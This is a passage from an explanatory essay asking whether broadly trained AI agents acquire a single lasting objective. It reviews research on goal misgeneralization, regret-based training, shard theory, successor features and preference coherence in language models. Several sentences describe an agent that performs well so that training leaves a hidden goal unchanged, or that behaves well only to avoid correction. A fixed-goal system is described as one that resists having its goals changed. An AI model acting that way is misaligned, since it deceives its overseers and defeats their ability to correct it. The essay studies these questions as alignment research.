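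Both sides use human evolution as an example. Natural selection favoured genes that left more copies, and it produced people who can plan. cfoster0 notes that people use this ability for whatever they want, and few plan to maximise the spread of their genes. Ruthenis replies that humans spent most of their history as hunter-gatherers under natural selection, so a powerful planning ability does not immediately free an agent from the process that produced it. That is a fair answer to the idea that a capable agent would escape training at once, but even after this long exposure to selection, people can still direct their planning to other ends.

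Ruthenis ended up unsure whether the generator pursues a fixed goal, emerges from a bundle of drives or is something more complicated. He expected gradient descent to leave it aimed at a proxy for R. He thought people aren't wrapper-minds, though they can behave like them when it is useful. Given these concessions, the argument that varied training requires an ability to adapt is still plausible, but the argument that this ability serves a single lasting goal is weaker.

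### Identifying a reward and adopting it

Varied environments make it much easier to find out what an agent is pursuing. Kareem Amin and Satinder Singh studied this in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016). An observer cannot identify an agent's reward from its behaviour in a single environment, because many rewards would produce the same behaviour. An agent that runs to the right in ordinary levels could be pursuing the coin, the wall or the far end, and a reward of zero for everything is consistent with any behaviour.

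Amin and Singh let the observer choose new environments and see how the agent behaves in each. If the observer can freely set the results of every action, a small (logarithmic) number of experiments is enough to recover the reward as fully as possible. Some ambiguity always remains because, for instance, doubling every reward leaves the best behaviour unchanged.

The platform game helps show why so few experiments can be enough. If an agent starts on the right and the coin is in an alcove halfway along, the coin, the right-hand wall and the far end are in three different places, so one run shows which one the agent seeks. If each test has only two outcomes and splits the remaining candidates evenly, ten tests can identify one goal among 1,024.

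Amin and Singh's observer starts with an agent that already pursues some reward optimally, and learns what that reward is. During training, the developer already has the reward, and the open question is what the agent will come to pursue. The result therefore gives less support than it appears to for Ruthenis's view that enough environments uniquely identify R. A set of levels that would let a perfect observer identify the coin as the goal contains enough information to specify that goal, but gradient descent may use the information only to build a bundle of rules or to improve the agent's knowledge of what earns reward.

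The method is still useful for testing a trained agent, provided the agent doesn't change its behaviour because of the test. If an agent took coins only to avoid being corrected, the observer would wrongly infer that it valued coins. The method also assumes that one reward explains the agent's behaviour in every environment. If the agent has several drives that respond differently in each environment, the observer may find no single reward that fits its behaviour in all of them.

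### When the coin moves

Langosco and colleagues ran a version of the platform experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained agents on automatically generated levels of CoinRun, where the agent starts on the left and the coin is at the right-hand end. When they put the coin elsewhere in test levels, the agents generally ignored it and ran to the end, skilfully avoiding obstacles. The agents sometimes touched the coin, but mostly by accident.

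The training levels differed in layout, obstacles and appearance, so the agents learned to cope with new levels, but the coin was always at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues then trained other agents with the coin placed randomly in a small share of levels. Agents missed the coin less often when its position was random in just a few per cent of levels, and they missed it even less as that share rose.

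This supports part of Ruthenis's argument, because training weakened a proxy once following it reduced reward. It also shows that the total number of environments is a poor measure of variety here, since a modest number of levels with a moved coin can change the goal more than a huge number of new layouts. The experiment doesn't test for a lasting objective, because an agent could learn to go to coins in CoinRun without having any aim beyond the game.

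Moving the coin also doesn't show exactly which proxy the original agents had learned. In levels that always start on the left, an agent would run past the coin whether it had learned to go to the right-hand wall, reach the far end or keep running right. Telling some of these apart would require mirrored levels, but those could also confuse an agent whose skills depend on moving in one direction.

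In another of their experiments, agents earned reward by opening chests, each of which required a key, so collecting keys was useful as a means. In training, chests outnumbered keys, so it made sense to collect every key. In the test, keys outnumbered chests, and the agents went on collecting keys they did not need. Collecting keys had never been a distraction in training, so nothing had pushed the agents to do it only when a key was useful.

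Ruthenis discusses a similar case from the same study, in which a mouse learned to head for the corner of a maze where the cheese had always been. He predicts that sufficiently varied training would make the agent seek the cheese itself. He also suggests that the agent would work out how to find alien cheese in a maze with an unfamiliar geometry. The CoinRun results make the first prediction credible if the cheese's position varies during training. They don't support the second, because moving a familiar object is a much smaller change than replacing both the object and the geometry.

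### Choosing levels by regret

Rare levels that separate two goals may have little influence on training, because they contribute little to the average reward. Suppose the coin is at the far end in 98% of levels and in an alcove in the other 2%. One agent seeks the far end and reaches it in 99% of levels, but never collects an alcove coin. Another seeks the coin but is slightly clumsier, and misses it in 4% of levels, wherever it is. The first agent still collects the coin more often, in about 97% of levels compared with 96%.

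| | Far-end seeker | Coin seeker |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward, ordinary levels | 0.99 | 0.96 |
| Average reward, alcove levels | 0 | 0.96 |
| Average over all levels | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Largest regret on either kind of level | 1 | 0.04 |

*Regret* is the best possible reward in a level minus the reward the agent obtains:

regret = (best possible expected reward) − (agent's expected reward)

The far-end seeker, which has the wrong goal, averages one percentage point higher than the coin seeker, even though the coin seeker finds alcove coins much more reliably. Judging the agents by their largest regret reverses the ranking. If the developer trains equally on both kinds of level, the far-end seeker's average falls to about 0.50, while the coin seeker's stays at 0.96.

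In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove that an agent can come close to the highest possible average reward and still pursue a proxy goal in situations where the proxy and the intended goal require different actions. In their setting, an agent that comes close to minimising its worst-case expected regret cannot do this.

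In the example, a perfect coin seeker would have zero regret in every level. Any agent whose worst regret is at most 0.1 must earn at least 0.9 in alcove levels, however rare they are in the original mix. An agent whose average reward is within 0.1 of the best possible could ignore alcove levels.

They also tested the idea in automatically generated grid worlds. Agents trained on random levels pursued proxies, while agents trained on levels chosen by regret were more robust. The regret-based methods did not find the ideal agent in every case, so the theoretical guarantee does not fully apply to current methods.

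A practical method usually doesn't know the best possible reward, so it has to estimate it. If the estimate is the agent's own best score and the agent has never touched an alcove coin, the estimate is zero and the level appears to have no regret. The level generator must also be able to produce alcove levels, because choosing levels by regret can give more weight to a rare disagreement between goals but can't correct for one that never appears.

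The success of these methods supports a more precise version of Ruthenis's intuition. Training pushes agents away from proxies when it seeks out situations where those proxies fail. This pressure depends on which environments the agent trains on, as well as how many. The evidence is about the agent's behaviour at the task, so it doesn't show whether that behaviour comes from one objective or a collection of rules.

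### Goals left over from earlier training

Agents can also retain a goal after training has moved on to another, as Brown and Young found in their maze agents. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps and had one fixed goal, a coloured shape such as a red cross. In each 8-by-8 maze, an agent earned 1 point for reaching the shape and lost 0.1 for every other step, with a limit of 200 steps.

The researchers trained 12 agents on a single goal, then trained a copy of each agent on each of eight second goals, which produced 96 more. They tested all 108 in mazes containing two objects, using all 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. For each pair, they ran 100 episodes and counted how often the agent reached each object first. Some objects had a colour or shape that had not appeared in the agent's training.

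A single score per object usually predicted which of two an agent would prefer, through a simple formula:

P(A before B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

If A's score is 1 higher than B's, the agent should choose A about 73% of the time. A lead of 2 raises this to about 88%. The agents never had to choose between two rewarded objects during training, so the reward did not require their choices to fit such a formula as well as they did.

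An agent could therefore have fairly coherent preferences that didn't match its latest reward. After two stages of training, agents still valued features of the first goal, even when those features played no part in the second. In this setting, training agents on a greater number of different features led them to pursue more kinds of object in the tests, instead of just one.

This result is not strong evidence against Ruthenis, who predicts that training removes a competing goal in proportion to how distracting it is. In the 108 agents' training mazes, the goal was the only object. If an agent first learned to seek red crosses and later earned reward for reaching black rings, there were no crosses in the second stage to distract it. Ruthenis would therefore expect its attraction to crosses to survive.

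Brown and Young later added agents that trained with unrewarded objects in the maze, bringing the total to 298. An agent that still prefers an object from earlier training can waste time going to it once it is unrewarded, but the reported findings about persistent values come only from the 108 agents trained without unrewarded objects. A closer test would train agents on one object, then reward another while keeping the first in view, and vary how much time a detour to the first object wastes.

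If two goals share a feature, training on them in the opposite order could also substantially change what the agent ends up valuing. Agents trained in either order would have seen the same two goals for the same number of steps, so variety can't explain the difference. Part of it may come from which goal was trained last, and mixing the goals throughout training might reduce the effect. But a developer can't predict an agent's goals from a list of its training tasks alone.

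Shape generally affected the agents' choices more than colour. The cross shape had the strongest effect and black the weakest. Since the reward fitted several preferences, the network's own tendencies helped determine which one it learned.

Brown and Young built a model called *latent policy gradients* to predict these preferences from an agent's training history. It represents the agent's motivations with a few numbers and simulates how training would adjust those numbers to earn more reward. The model predicted behaviour in new mazes well, including for kinds of training sequence it had not been fitted to. Goals may depend predictably on training history, at least for small networks and simple objects.

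### Are broadly useful motives reinforced more?

In *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025), Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, offer a general way to think about these results. In their model, a motive gains influence over an agent if it leads to behaviour that causes training to strengthen that motive. Motives that are useful in many contexts should then have an advantage, because training reinforces them more often.

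Suppose an agent trains equally in 1,000 contexts. A general motive such as "find out what counts as success here and achieve it" might help in all of them, while "head for the far end" helps in only ten. If each motive gains strength whenever it contributes to a reward, the general one will have 100 times as many opportunities to strengthen. When the agent enters a new context, the general motive will already be strong, while a motive specialised for that context must develop from nothing.

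The maze experiments give this reasoning some direct support. When both stages of training rewarded the same feature, agents valued it more than when only the second stage rewarded it. They also valued the second goal's new feature less than they otherwise would have. A plausible explanation is that an agent already attracted to red will reach a red ring without caring about its shape, so the reward does little to make it value rings. An early general motive could similarly prevent more specialised ones from forming.

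But training also rewarded the shared feature for 6 million steps instead of 3 million, all in mazes of the same kind. The result supports the idea that repeated reinforcement strengthens a motive, but it doesn't show that spreading the same amount of reinforcement across more contexts would do so.

The total number of reinforcements can also be a poor guide to which motive prevails, because motives compete in particular situations. In the ten contexts where heading for the far end works, doing so may be faster and more reliable than working out what counts as success. It would then earn more reward there and could take over, even though the general motive remains stronger elsewhere. Continued practice on the same contexts gives such special cases more time to develop, much as small transformers sometimes drifted from a general method to stored answers. The result could be a general motive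 with many exceptions, or a patchwork of narrow motives with no general one. Mallen and Shlegeris count a patchwork of context-dependent motives among the possible results of training.

A world model, a habit of looking around and an ability to plan are also useful in many contexts, so training should reinforce them often. None of these is a lasting goal. So evidence that training strengthens whatever is widely useful is evidence for general abilities at least as much as for general goals.

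Several very different goals could produce the same high-scoring behaviour across the whole training distribution. An agent could care about the task its developers intended, the reward itself, or following instructions. It could also care about something unrelated and perform well so that training leaves that goal unchanged. Training could reinforce all of these equally often, so the frequency of reinforcement can't determine which one the agent will have. That depends on which goal forms first, which is easiest for the network to represent, and whether any training situation makes them lead to different actions.

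## Can many reusable skills give broad competence without an overall objective?

If training strengthens abilities that are useful in many contexts, an agent could acquire many of them without an overall objective. This would explain broad competence only if the abilities also cover tasks that were absent from training. The agent would lack a lasting objective only if whatever selects among its abilities also lacks one.

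### Why expect a goal at the top?

People who argue about artificial general intelligence (AGI), or AI with broadly human-level abilities, often assume that it will have one final goal that nothing inside the system can change, and an outermost process that chooses which ability to use at each moment to serve that goal. In *Why assume AGIs will optimize for fixed goals?* (2022), nostalgebraist asks why anyone should expect this structure, since it does not explain the system's competence. If an AI that wants to make paperclips plays chess well, it does so with a routine aimed at winning at chess, and wanting paperclips doesn't help it choose a move. The same is true of much more general abilities, such as planning, proving theorems or working out what people are thinking.

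Humans are the main counterexample to the claim that broad competence requires a fixed overall goal. They became far more capable than other apes, yet their goals often change over time, and they often welcome the change. A system built around a fixed goal would try to prevent such changes.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, describes human intelligence as the ability to follow chains of events from one domain into another. A chess move can win a game, which wins a tournament, which brings in prize money, which pays for a car to fetch milk. nostalgebraist accepts that people reason like this, but points out that they can do so without a single overall goal. For example, the person who plans the trip for milk may play chess the next evening just for fun.

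The argument shows that competence at many tasks is weak evidence that an agent has a fixed goal. It doesn't show that advanced AI will lack one, because humans are only one example, and an agent could have a fixed goal even if that goal contributed nothing to its skill at chess.

### Values that depend on context

Shard theory describes what an agent might have instead of a fixed goal. Quintin Pope and Alex Turner proposed it in 2022, mainly as an account of human values. A *shard* is an influence on decisions that reinforcement has built up and that is active in particular contexts.

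*The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), a summary from CHAI, the research centre where Turner then worked, gives an example. When a person sees a friend smile, the brain's reward system responds, and the brain strengthens the thoughts that led to the smile, such as deciding to visit the friend or tell a joke. After many such events, the person has a friendship shard, which affects decisions in situations like those that built it.

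Shards can become quite sophisticated. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* (2024) recounts Pope and Turner's example of a baby who enjoys juice. The baby learns to grab a juice pouch, then to move around to find one, and then to model where one might be. By that stage, the shard uses a world model, and an older child might search through several plans for getting juice. But if the desire fades when the context changes, it doesn't govern the rest of the child's behaviour. When several shards are active at once, each makes the plans it favours more likely, which Pope and Turner compare to bidding.

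The theory might also apply to AI, since developers often train it by reinforcement too. AXRP (2023), an interview podcast on which Pope appeared, describes the alternatives as "ruthless coherent utility optimization" and "a mishmash of contextually activated desires".

Under shard theory, more varied training could produce either more shards or something like a single objective, although the theory's supporters expect a mixture. Rewarding different things in different contexts should produce more shards, but rewarding the same thing everywhere could make one shard active in almost every context, and that shard would be hard to distinguish from a lasting objective.

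The evidence for shard theory is also limited. *Shard theory: is it true for humans?* argues that the theory neglects top-down influences on how people learn values. For example, someone may decide on principle to stop eating meat and only later come to dislike it. The maze agents that kept preferences from earlier training are consistent with shard theory, but also with any other theory in which old preferences persist.

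### General capability from bounded services

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler makes a similar case about whole AI systems. He argues that people could get general capability from a large collection of AI services that each perform a limited kind of task, such as translation. The collection can keep growing because developing new services is itself a service. Drexler summarised the claim in a talk the same year, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, as "Automated service development is general intelligence".

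Suppose a hospital needs software to read a new kind of scan. One service could gather examples, another could train several candidate programs, and a third could test them before doctors approve one. Together, the services can do a task that none of them could do before, and none needs a goal beyond its own part of the work.

Drexler separates how much a system knows from how much it tries to do. A translation service may benefit from very broad knowledge of the world while its task stays narrow. He accepts that each service might count as a rational agent in the technical sense of having consistent preferences, but argues that a system made up of such agents need not maximise anything as a whole. He warns that services could help someone build a dangerous agent, and he calls for more study of how to prevent agent-like behaviour from emerging among services.

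Four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, Drexler judged that his abstract model fitted reality "quite well", even though language models had developed very differently from anything he had expected. He was assessing his own theory, and language models complicate it because many services, such as translation, coding and answering medical questions, can now share one network's weights. Drexler gives good reasons to think that broad capability doesn't require a single agent with a single goal, but his model mostly describes how developers could organise AI, rather than what forms inside one network trained on many tasks. Some customers may also prefer a single agent that they can tell to make money by any legal means.

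### A new task as a set of weights

*Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* (Barreto, Dabney and colleagues, 2016) gives an exact procedure by which a single agent could use stored skills to handle a new task. It applies to tasks that differ only in their rewards, while the world and its rules stay the same.

They describe what happens at each step with a list of features, φ, such as the number of plates the robot has just cleared. A task is a list of weights, w, which gives the value of each feature. The reward at each step is:

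r = w₁φ₁ + w₂φ₂ + …

For each skill, the agent learns how much of each feature it can expect in total if it takes a certain action now and then follows that skill. Later amounts count for less, by a factor γ per step. These expected totals are the skill's *successor features*, ψ. Since the reward at every step is a weighted sum of features, the expected total reward is the same weighted sum of the totals:

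value of an action under a skill = w₁ψ₁ + w₂ψ₂ + …

When the task changes, the agent only has to insert the new weights, without relearning the skills. It then scores every available action under every skill and takes the action with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues call this *generalised policy improvement*.

Suppose a household robot has learned one skill for clearing plates and another for clearing glasses. When it trained the first skill, it earned 1 point per plate and nothing for glasses. When it trained the second, the rewards were reversed. Now the owner wants the plates cleared but the glasses left, because the guests are still drinking. The reward weights for this task are 1 for plates and −1 for glasses, and neither skill was trained on it.

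The robot stands in a hallway and can go to the dining room or the terrace. The dining room has more plates, but many have glasses on them.

| Skill the robot would follow | First move | Plates | Glasses | Score on the new task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear plates | Dining room | 8 | 5 | 8 − 5 = 3 |
| Clear plates | Terrace | 6 | 1 | 6 − 1 = 5 |
| Clear glasses | Dining room | 3 | 9 | 3 − 9 = −6 |
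| Clear glasses | Terrace | 2 | 7 | 2 − 7 = −5 |

The highest score is 5, so the robot goes to the terrace. Neither skill would have made that choice here on its own. Each would have sent the robot to the dining room, where it could clear 8 plates instead of 6, or 9 glasses instead of 7. If the guests leave and the owner wants everything cleared, both weights become 1. The four scores are then 13, 7, 12 and 9, so the robot goes to the dining room.

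The robot repeats the comparison after each move and can switch skills whenever another scores higher. Barreto and colleagues prove that if its predictions are exact, the resulting policy is at least as good as every stored skill from every starting point. If the predictions can be wrong by up to ε, the policy falls short of the best skill by at most 2ε/(1 − γ).

### Is the robot pursuing a goal?

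The robot is a goal-conditioned agent, with the weights as its goal. It also compares actions by their predicted results, so it does search, but only shallowly. It looks up a total it learned earlier and never simulates the steps between going to the terrace and clearing the sixth plate.

This makes skills and search less distinct than they first seemed. *Fast reinforcement learning through the composition of behaviours* (Barreto, Hou and colleagues, 2020) describes successor features as a middle ground between the two. An agent with one stored value per action can decide quickly, but it has to learn again when its goal changes. An agent with a full model can handle any goal, but the model is hard to build and planning with it can take a lot of computation. Successor features summarise the consequences of a few known behaviours, so the agent needs a much smaller model.

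However, the robot has no lasting objective. Changing the weights can reverse its choice, and nothing in the procedure resists the change. If the owner sets the weights, the owner also sets the goal. An agent like this can pursue many goals without having one of its own.

But every goal the robot can pursue is a weighted sum of features, which can't express "clear the plates, then lay the dessert forks" unless one of the features records whether the plates are gone. The world-model theorem concerns agents that are good at long sequences of subgoals, so it doesn't apply to this robot.

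### What the method achieved

In the 2016 experiments, an agent moved through four rooms, collecting some objects and avoiding others on its way to an exit. There were three types of object, and their values changed 250 times. Barreto and colleagues found that an agent using their method earned more than twice the average reward of an agent using another method that also reused old policies. That second agent earned about twice as much as one that used neither method. The benefit of Barreto and colleagues' method remained when the agent had to learn suitable features from its first 20 tasks.

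They also trained a simulated robot arm to reach four of twelve target positions. As it practised one target, it got better at reaching the others, including the eight it had never trained on. But the features were the distances from the arm to all twelve targets, so the designers had already given the agent the quantities that would matter in the new tasks.

The 2020 article describes a simpler test, in which an agent collected coffee and food on a 10-by-10 grid. The agent had learned one skill for seeking coffee and another for seeking food. When the new task was to seek coffee and avoid food, it did well immediately, even though it had never been trained to avoid anything. An ordinary learner began badly and took a long time to catch up, but eventually did better. In another experiment, a simulated four-legged robot learned to walk in three directions and could then walk in any direction.

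These results show that a few skills can cover many more tasks than they were trained on, without a lasting overall objective. But people chose the learning method and the rule for combining skills, so the results don't show that a large network would develop the same arrangement by itself.

### Counting combinations

Two theories from 2023 try to explain the broad competence of language models in terms of skills. In *A Theory for Emergence of Complex Skills in Language Models*, Sanjeev Arora and Anirudh Goyal argue from the number of ways skills can combine. A model with 1,000 skills can combine them in 499,500 pairs and about 8 trillion sets of five. No collection of text could include a good example of every set of five, so a model that does well on randomly chosen sets must be able to combine skills in ways that don't appear in its training text.

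Arora and Goyal assume that each piece of text calls for a random set of skills, and that a model's prediction errors reflect failures to apply them. Under these assumptions, they show that as models grow, competence at combinations of skills can improve about as fast as competence at single skills, even if training doesn't cover each combination separately.

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, by Eric Michaud and colleagues, explains why larger models improve smoothly. It treats a network's abilities as separate units, which the network learns roughly in order of how often they are useful. If the share of predictions that depend on the k-th most useful unit is proportional to 1/k^(α+1), then after the network has learned the first n units, the share that depend on the rest is roughly proportional to 1/n^α.

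If α = 1, a network with the ten most useful units still lacks the unit it needs for about 6% of predictions. With 100 units, this falls to about 0.6%. Each unit may appear suddenly, but the average over thousands of them improves smoothly. A steady rise in general performance therefore doesn't require a general method or a goal, though it doesn't rule them out, because one of the units could be a search procedure.

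Neither theory guarantees that a network can use its skills in a new order. The robot arms in *MA-VLA* had practised every movement they needed, yet they mostly failed to stack cubes in an unfamiliar order.

Combinations also fail when the individual skills are unreliable. The best model on RoboCasa365's household tasks succeeded in 43% of attempts at single-skill tasks. If every skill had that chance of success, independently of the others, two in a row would succeed about 18% of the time and three about 8%. The model succeeded in 9.6% of attempts at the multi-step tasks it had trained on, which is between those two rates. Even if each skill worked 95% of the time, a robot would complete a 15-step chore in fewer than half of its attempts. A planner that relied on these skills would have similar trouble unless it detected and corrected mistakes.

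SIMA 2 had more success with new combinations. To reach the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it only had to identify the right house and walk there in the usual way. Stacking cubes in a new order is harder because each step changes the conditions for the next.

### When no stored skill helps

A collection of skills may be no use on a truly new task. Barreto and colleagues (2020) illustrate this with an agent that commutes to an office and can stop at two cafes on the way. Cafe A has better food and cafe B has better coffee. The agent knows three routes: one through A, one through B, and a long one that goes through a park and passes A, then B.

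On a day when the agent wants both good food and good coffee, the best plan is to go straight to A, then to B, then to work. None of its three routes does this. At home, the route through A has the highest score, so the agent sets off that way. At A, the rest of the long route scores higher than the rest of its current one, so it switches and continues to B, combining parts of two old routes into a new one. If it had never learned a route from A to B, it would never have made this trip, though a planner with a map of the same streets could have found the way.

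The mathematical guarantee for new tasks has a similar limit. The 2016 paper shows that the agent's loss, compared with the best policy for the new task, is at most:

2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

Here φ_max is the largest possible size of the features at one step, and d is the distance between the new weights and the closest weights the agent has trained on. Suppose γ = 0.9, φ_max = 1 and the predictions are perfect. If the new weights are 0.05 away from the closest trained weights, the loss is at most 1. The task of clearing plates but leaving glasses is 1 away from the plate skill's own task, so the bound is 20. No policy could score more than about 14 on that task, so the bound gives no useful information, even though the robot made a sensible choice.

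A developer could train more skills until every possible task is close to one of them, as Barreto and colleagues suggest. But the number of skills needed grows exponentially with the number of features. Suppose each weight can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, and the developer wants some stored skill to match every weight to within 0.1. Each feature then needs ten values, so two features require 100 skills and ten features require 10 billion. In the experiments, agents often do much better than the guarantee, but they might not on an unusual task.

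One reply from defenders of the skills view is that old skills can still help an agent learn. In *Fast reinforcement learning with generalized policy updates* (2020), the source of the cafe example, Barreto and colleagues point out that an agent can use its existing solutions to explore even when the new task isn't a mixture of old ones. A robot that can already open doors and carry objects will discover more in an unfamiliar house than one that moves at random. Drexler would have the development service build whatever is missing.

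A more direct reply is that planning can itself be one of the skills. A commuter who knows no route from A to B can look at a map, find one, and put the map away. This answers the objection, but it implies that a broadly capable agent needs some flexible search beyond its stored responses. The remaining disagreement is whether that search always serves the same end. As cfoster0 argued against Thane Ruthenis, an agent can use a powerful planner as a temporary tool.

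### When skills pull in different directions

An agent with many skills might also waste time switching between them. The robot could set off for the terrace, turn back for the dining room, and clear nothing. Generalised policy improvement prevents this if the weights stay the same and the predictions are accurate, because the combined policy can't do worse than the best single skill. Inaccurate predictions weaken this guarantee. In the hallway, the best two scores differ by only 2 points, so errors of slightly more than 1 point in each could send the robot the wrong way.

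The protection doesn't apply when the weights change. If a robot values bare counters in the afternoon and a laid table in the evening, it may clear away the plates at four and bring them back at six. Each action is best for the weights at the time, but together they waste effort.

One reply to nostalgebraist's post argues that conflicts like this tend to make unstable goals stable. Its example is Alice, who turns into a werewolf at every full moon and then wants very different things. Once human Alice is capable enough, she will want to chain up the werewolf or cure herself. Alternatively, the two might agree to become a single agent with a compromise goal, because both lose if they keep undoing each other's actions. On this view, an agent that starts with many competing drives will move towards one lasting objective as it becomes more capable.

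That reasoning is plausible for parts that can foresee what the others will do and have some way to stop them. The plate and glass skills can do neither. Training could still discourage the waste, but only if the waste is penalised. If the afternoon and evening are separate training episodes, and the kitchen is reset between them, the robot loses no reward by undoing its earlier work. Training on thousands of unconnected tasks may therefore put very little pressure on an agent to reconcile what it values in different contexts, while a single long task with many parts would put much more.

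An agent can also reconcile its values without reducing them to one. In an example from another reply, a person with ordinary values, such as being kind and not stealing, has to choose a charity. These values give little guidance, so the person adopts a more general principle, such as doing the most good overall. The principle then conflicts with some of the older values in familiar situations, and the person may restrict it to certain decisions, adjust it or give it up. The person's values become more consistent but still differ from one situation to another.

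The same reply accepts that sufficiently rational parts should agree on a joint policy that wastes nothing, and that the whole would then behave as though it had a single goal. Another commenter doubts this for an AI that works like an internal market, where parts compete for computing resources and may have no reason to settle on one goal. The commenter sees no contradiction in expecting that the first AI systems to transform society won't have a single final goal but that sufficiently advanced ones will. If that expectation is right, studying present-day agents can't settle the question for much more capable ones.

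### Does the selector become the goal pursuer?

Something has to choose among the skills, and whatever does so could itself be the goal pursuer that the skills view was meant to avoid. In the household robot, a rule makes the choice by multiplying the predictions by the weights and taking the highest score. That rule pursues a goal whenever it has a set of weights, but whether the robot has a lasting objective depends on where the weights come from.

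| Source of the weights | Household example | Lasting objective? |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction | The owner asks for the plates but not the glasses | No |
| The agent's own condition | The robot looks for a charger when its battery is low | No, unless this serves some further goal |
| The surroundings | Seeing guests makes the robot leave glasses alone | No, unless this serves some further goal |
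| Fixed by training | The robot values bare counters at all times | Yes, if these weights govern everything it does |

Barreto and colleagues mention that an animal's weights change with its internal state, since water is worth more when it is thirsty and food is worth more when it is hungry. They add that an agent could work out the weights from its observations before receiving any reward. This is quite close to shard theory, in which the situation determines which values are active, although shard theory has no exact formula for combining them.

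A critic can reply that the process that produces the weights is itself the real goal. If a robot clears plates after dinner, leaves glasses out during a party and lays the table before breakfast, its lasting objective may be to be a good host. That description may be useful, but a fixed rule for changing goals could produce the same behaviour. One test is whether the robot acts in one context for the sake of another. A robot that wants to be a good host might wash extra glasses in the afternoon because guests are coming in the evening. If its weights simply change when guests appear, it has no reason to prepare, unless preparation earned reward in training.

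Training on varied goals favours a selector that takes its weights from the instruction. If training instead uses a single reward across thousands of kitchens, fixed weights can work in all of them. A selector with a lasting objective is therefore most likely to develop when training varies the environment but keeps the same goal.

An agent without a lasting objective could still be dangerous. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's post points out that a mind whose goals keep changing will still seek most of the things that help with almost any goal, such as resources. nostalgebraist nevertheless expects the lack of a fixed goal to matter, because an agent without one might be morally uncertain and open to persuasion, as people are.

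## Do language models, trained on the widest mix of tasks, act on one overall objective?

Language models have trained on more varied material than any game-playing agent or household robot, so they are the broadest available test of whether varied training produces one overall objective. Unlike the XLand agents, they have learned from the writing of many people, each with their own aims.

### How broad the training is

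In *pre-training*, a model learns to predict the next token in an enormous collection of documents, such as books, news articles, code and forum conversations. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), of Claude's developer Anthropic, point out in *The Persona Selection Model* that predicting such different documents takes different abilities. Continuing a worked multiplication requires arithmetic, for example, and continuing a story requires a model of what its characters want. In *post-training*, developers adjust the model's replies to suit their preferences, which turns a predictor of text into an assistant.

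Post-training increasingly includes reinforcement learning in many *environments*, which supply tasks and automatically check the results. The number of environments is an ambiguous measure of breadth. According to *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026), researchers use "environment scaling" to mean collecting more attempts at a fixed benchmark, adding tasks under the same rules, or building worlds with new rules.

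*RLVE* (2025) reports an experiment that trained four models on collections of environments of different sizes, then tested them on 50 environments kept out of training. Larger collections consistently gave better results. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so new kinds of problem seem to help in a way that more practice on the old kinds does not.

*EnvFactory* (2026) reports a similar pattern for models that use software tools. Three small models improved as the number of environments rose from 50 to 75 and then to 85. The second gain was smaller, which the paper describes as diminishing returns, but the second step added only 10 environments, compared with 25 in the first. *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compares training on 25,000 real coding-contest problems with training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments.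 The synthetic set led to better results on mathematics tests despite being smaller. Its problems also differed in kind from the contest problems, so the number of environments may not fully explain the difference in results.

These experiments measure transfer to new tasks, so they add to the evidence for adaptation. They don't show whether more environments change what a model aims at. Research on that question mostly compares finished models, which differ in size, data and how much developers rewarded them for correct final answers.

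### Preferences that fit a single ranking

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of a shared set of values behind a model's choices. They used 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They repeatedly asked each of 23 models which of two outcomes it would prefer, swapping the order to allow for a bias towards the first option.

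They then gave each outcome an average score, μ, and a variance, σ², to allow for inconsistent answers. The predicted chance that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ( (μ_x − μ_y) / √(σ_x² + σ_y²) )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns any number into a probability. If x scores 1 higher than y and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time. When one set of scores predicts most of a model's choices, the model's preferences fit a single ranking.

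The fit improved as models became more capable. Mazeika and colleagues counted cycles, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in 25% of sets of three options, but the rate fell below 1% in the largest models. Larger models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results. In open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models chose their highest-scoring option more than 60% of the time.

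Developers are unlikely to have intended some of the preferences. For example, GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life.

The results from Mazeika and colleagues are the best evidence for unity in the models' preferences, but they don't show that broad training caused it. The study compared models by their scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and models with higher scores tend to differ in many other ways. It also found that more capable models had preferences more similar to one another's, and suggested overlapping pre-training data as the cause. Testing that suggestion would require models of the same size trained on narrower and wider collections of text.

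A consistent ranking also need not be an objective, since a film critic can rank 500 films without trying to bring anything about. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) distinguishes stated preferences, which Mazeika and colleagues measured, from revealed preferences, which appear in choices the model has reason to think are real. It cites 2026 research that found only moderate coherence in revealed preferences, and other work that found that different models state almost identical values but often behave inconsistently with them.

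*Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) uses models' choices under uncertainty to estimate how they trade off different kinds of mistake, such as false alarms and missed cases. These estimates described the models' later actions substantially better than the models' stated preferences did. A model can therefore have stable trade-offs within one kind of decision, whether or not the same values govern its other decisions.

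The form of the question may matter too. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate how much a person would pay for things. If someone would pay $10 for a mug and $6 for a bowl, a $4 payment should make up for swapping the mug for the bowl. The models' answers were not consistent in this way, and no single set of values could faithfully summarise them. But the models were judging someone else's preferences, so the result doesn't contradict the findings about their own preferences.

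### Do preferred outcomes change the work?

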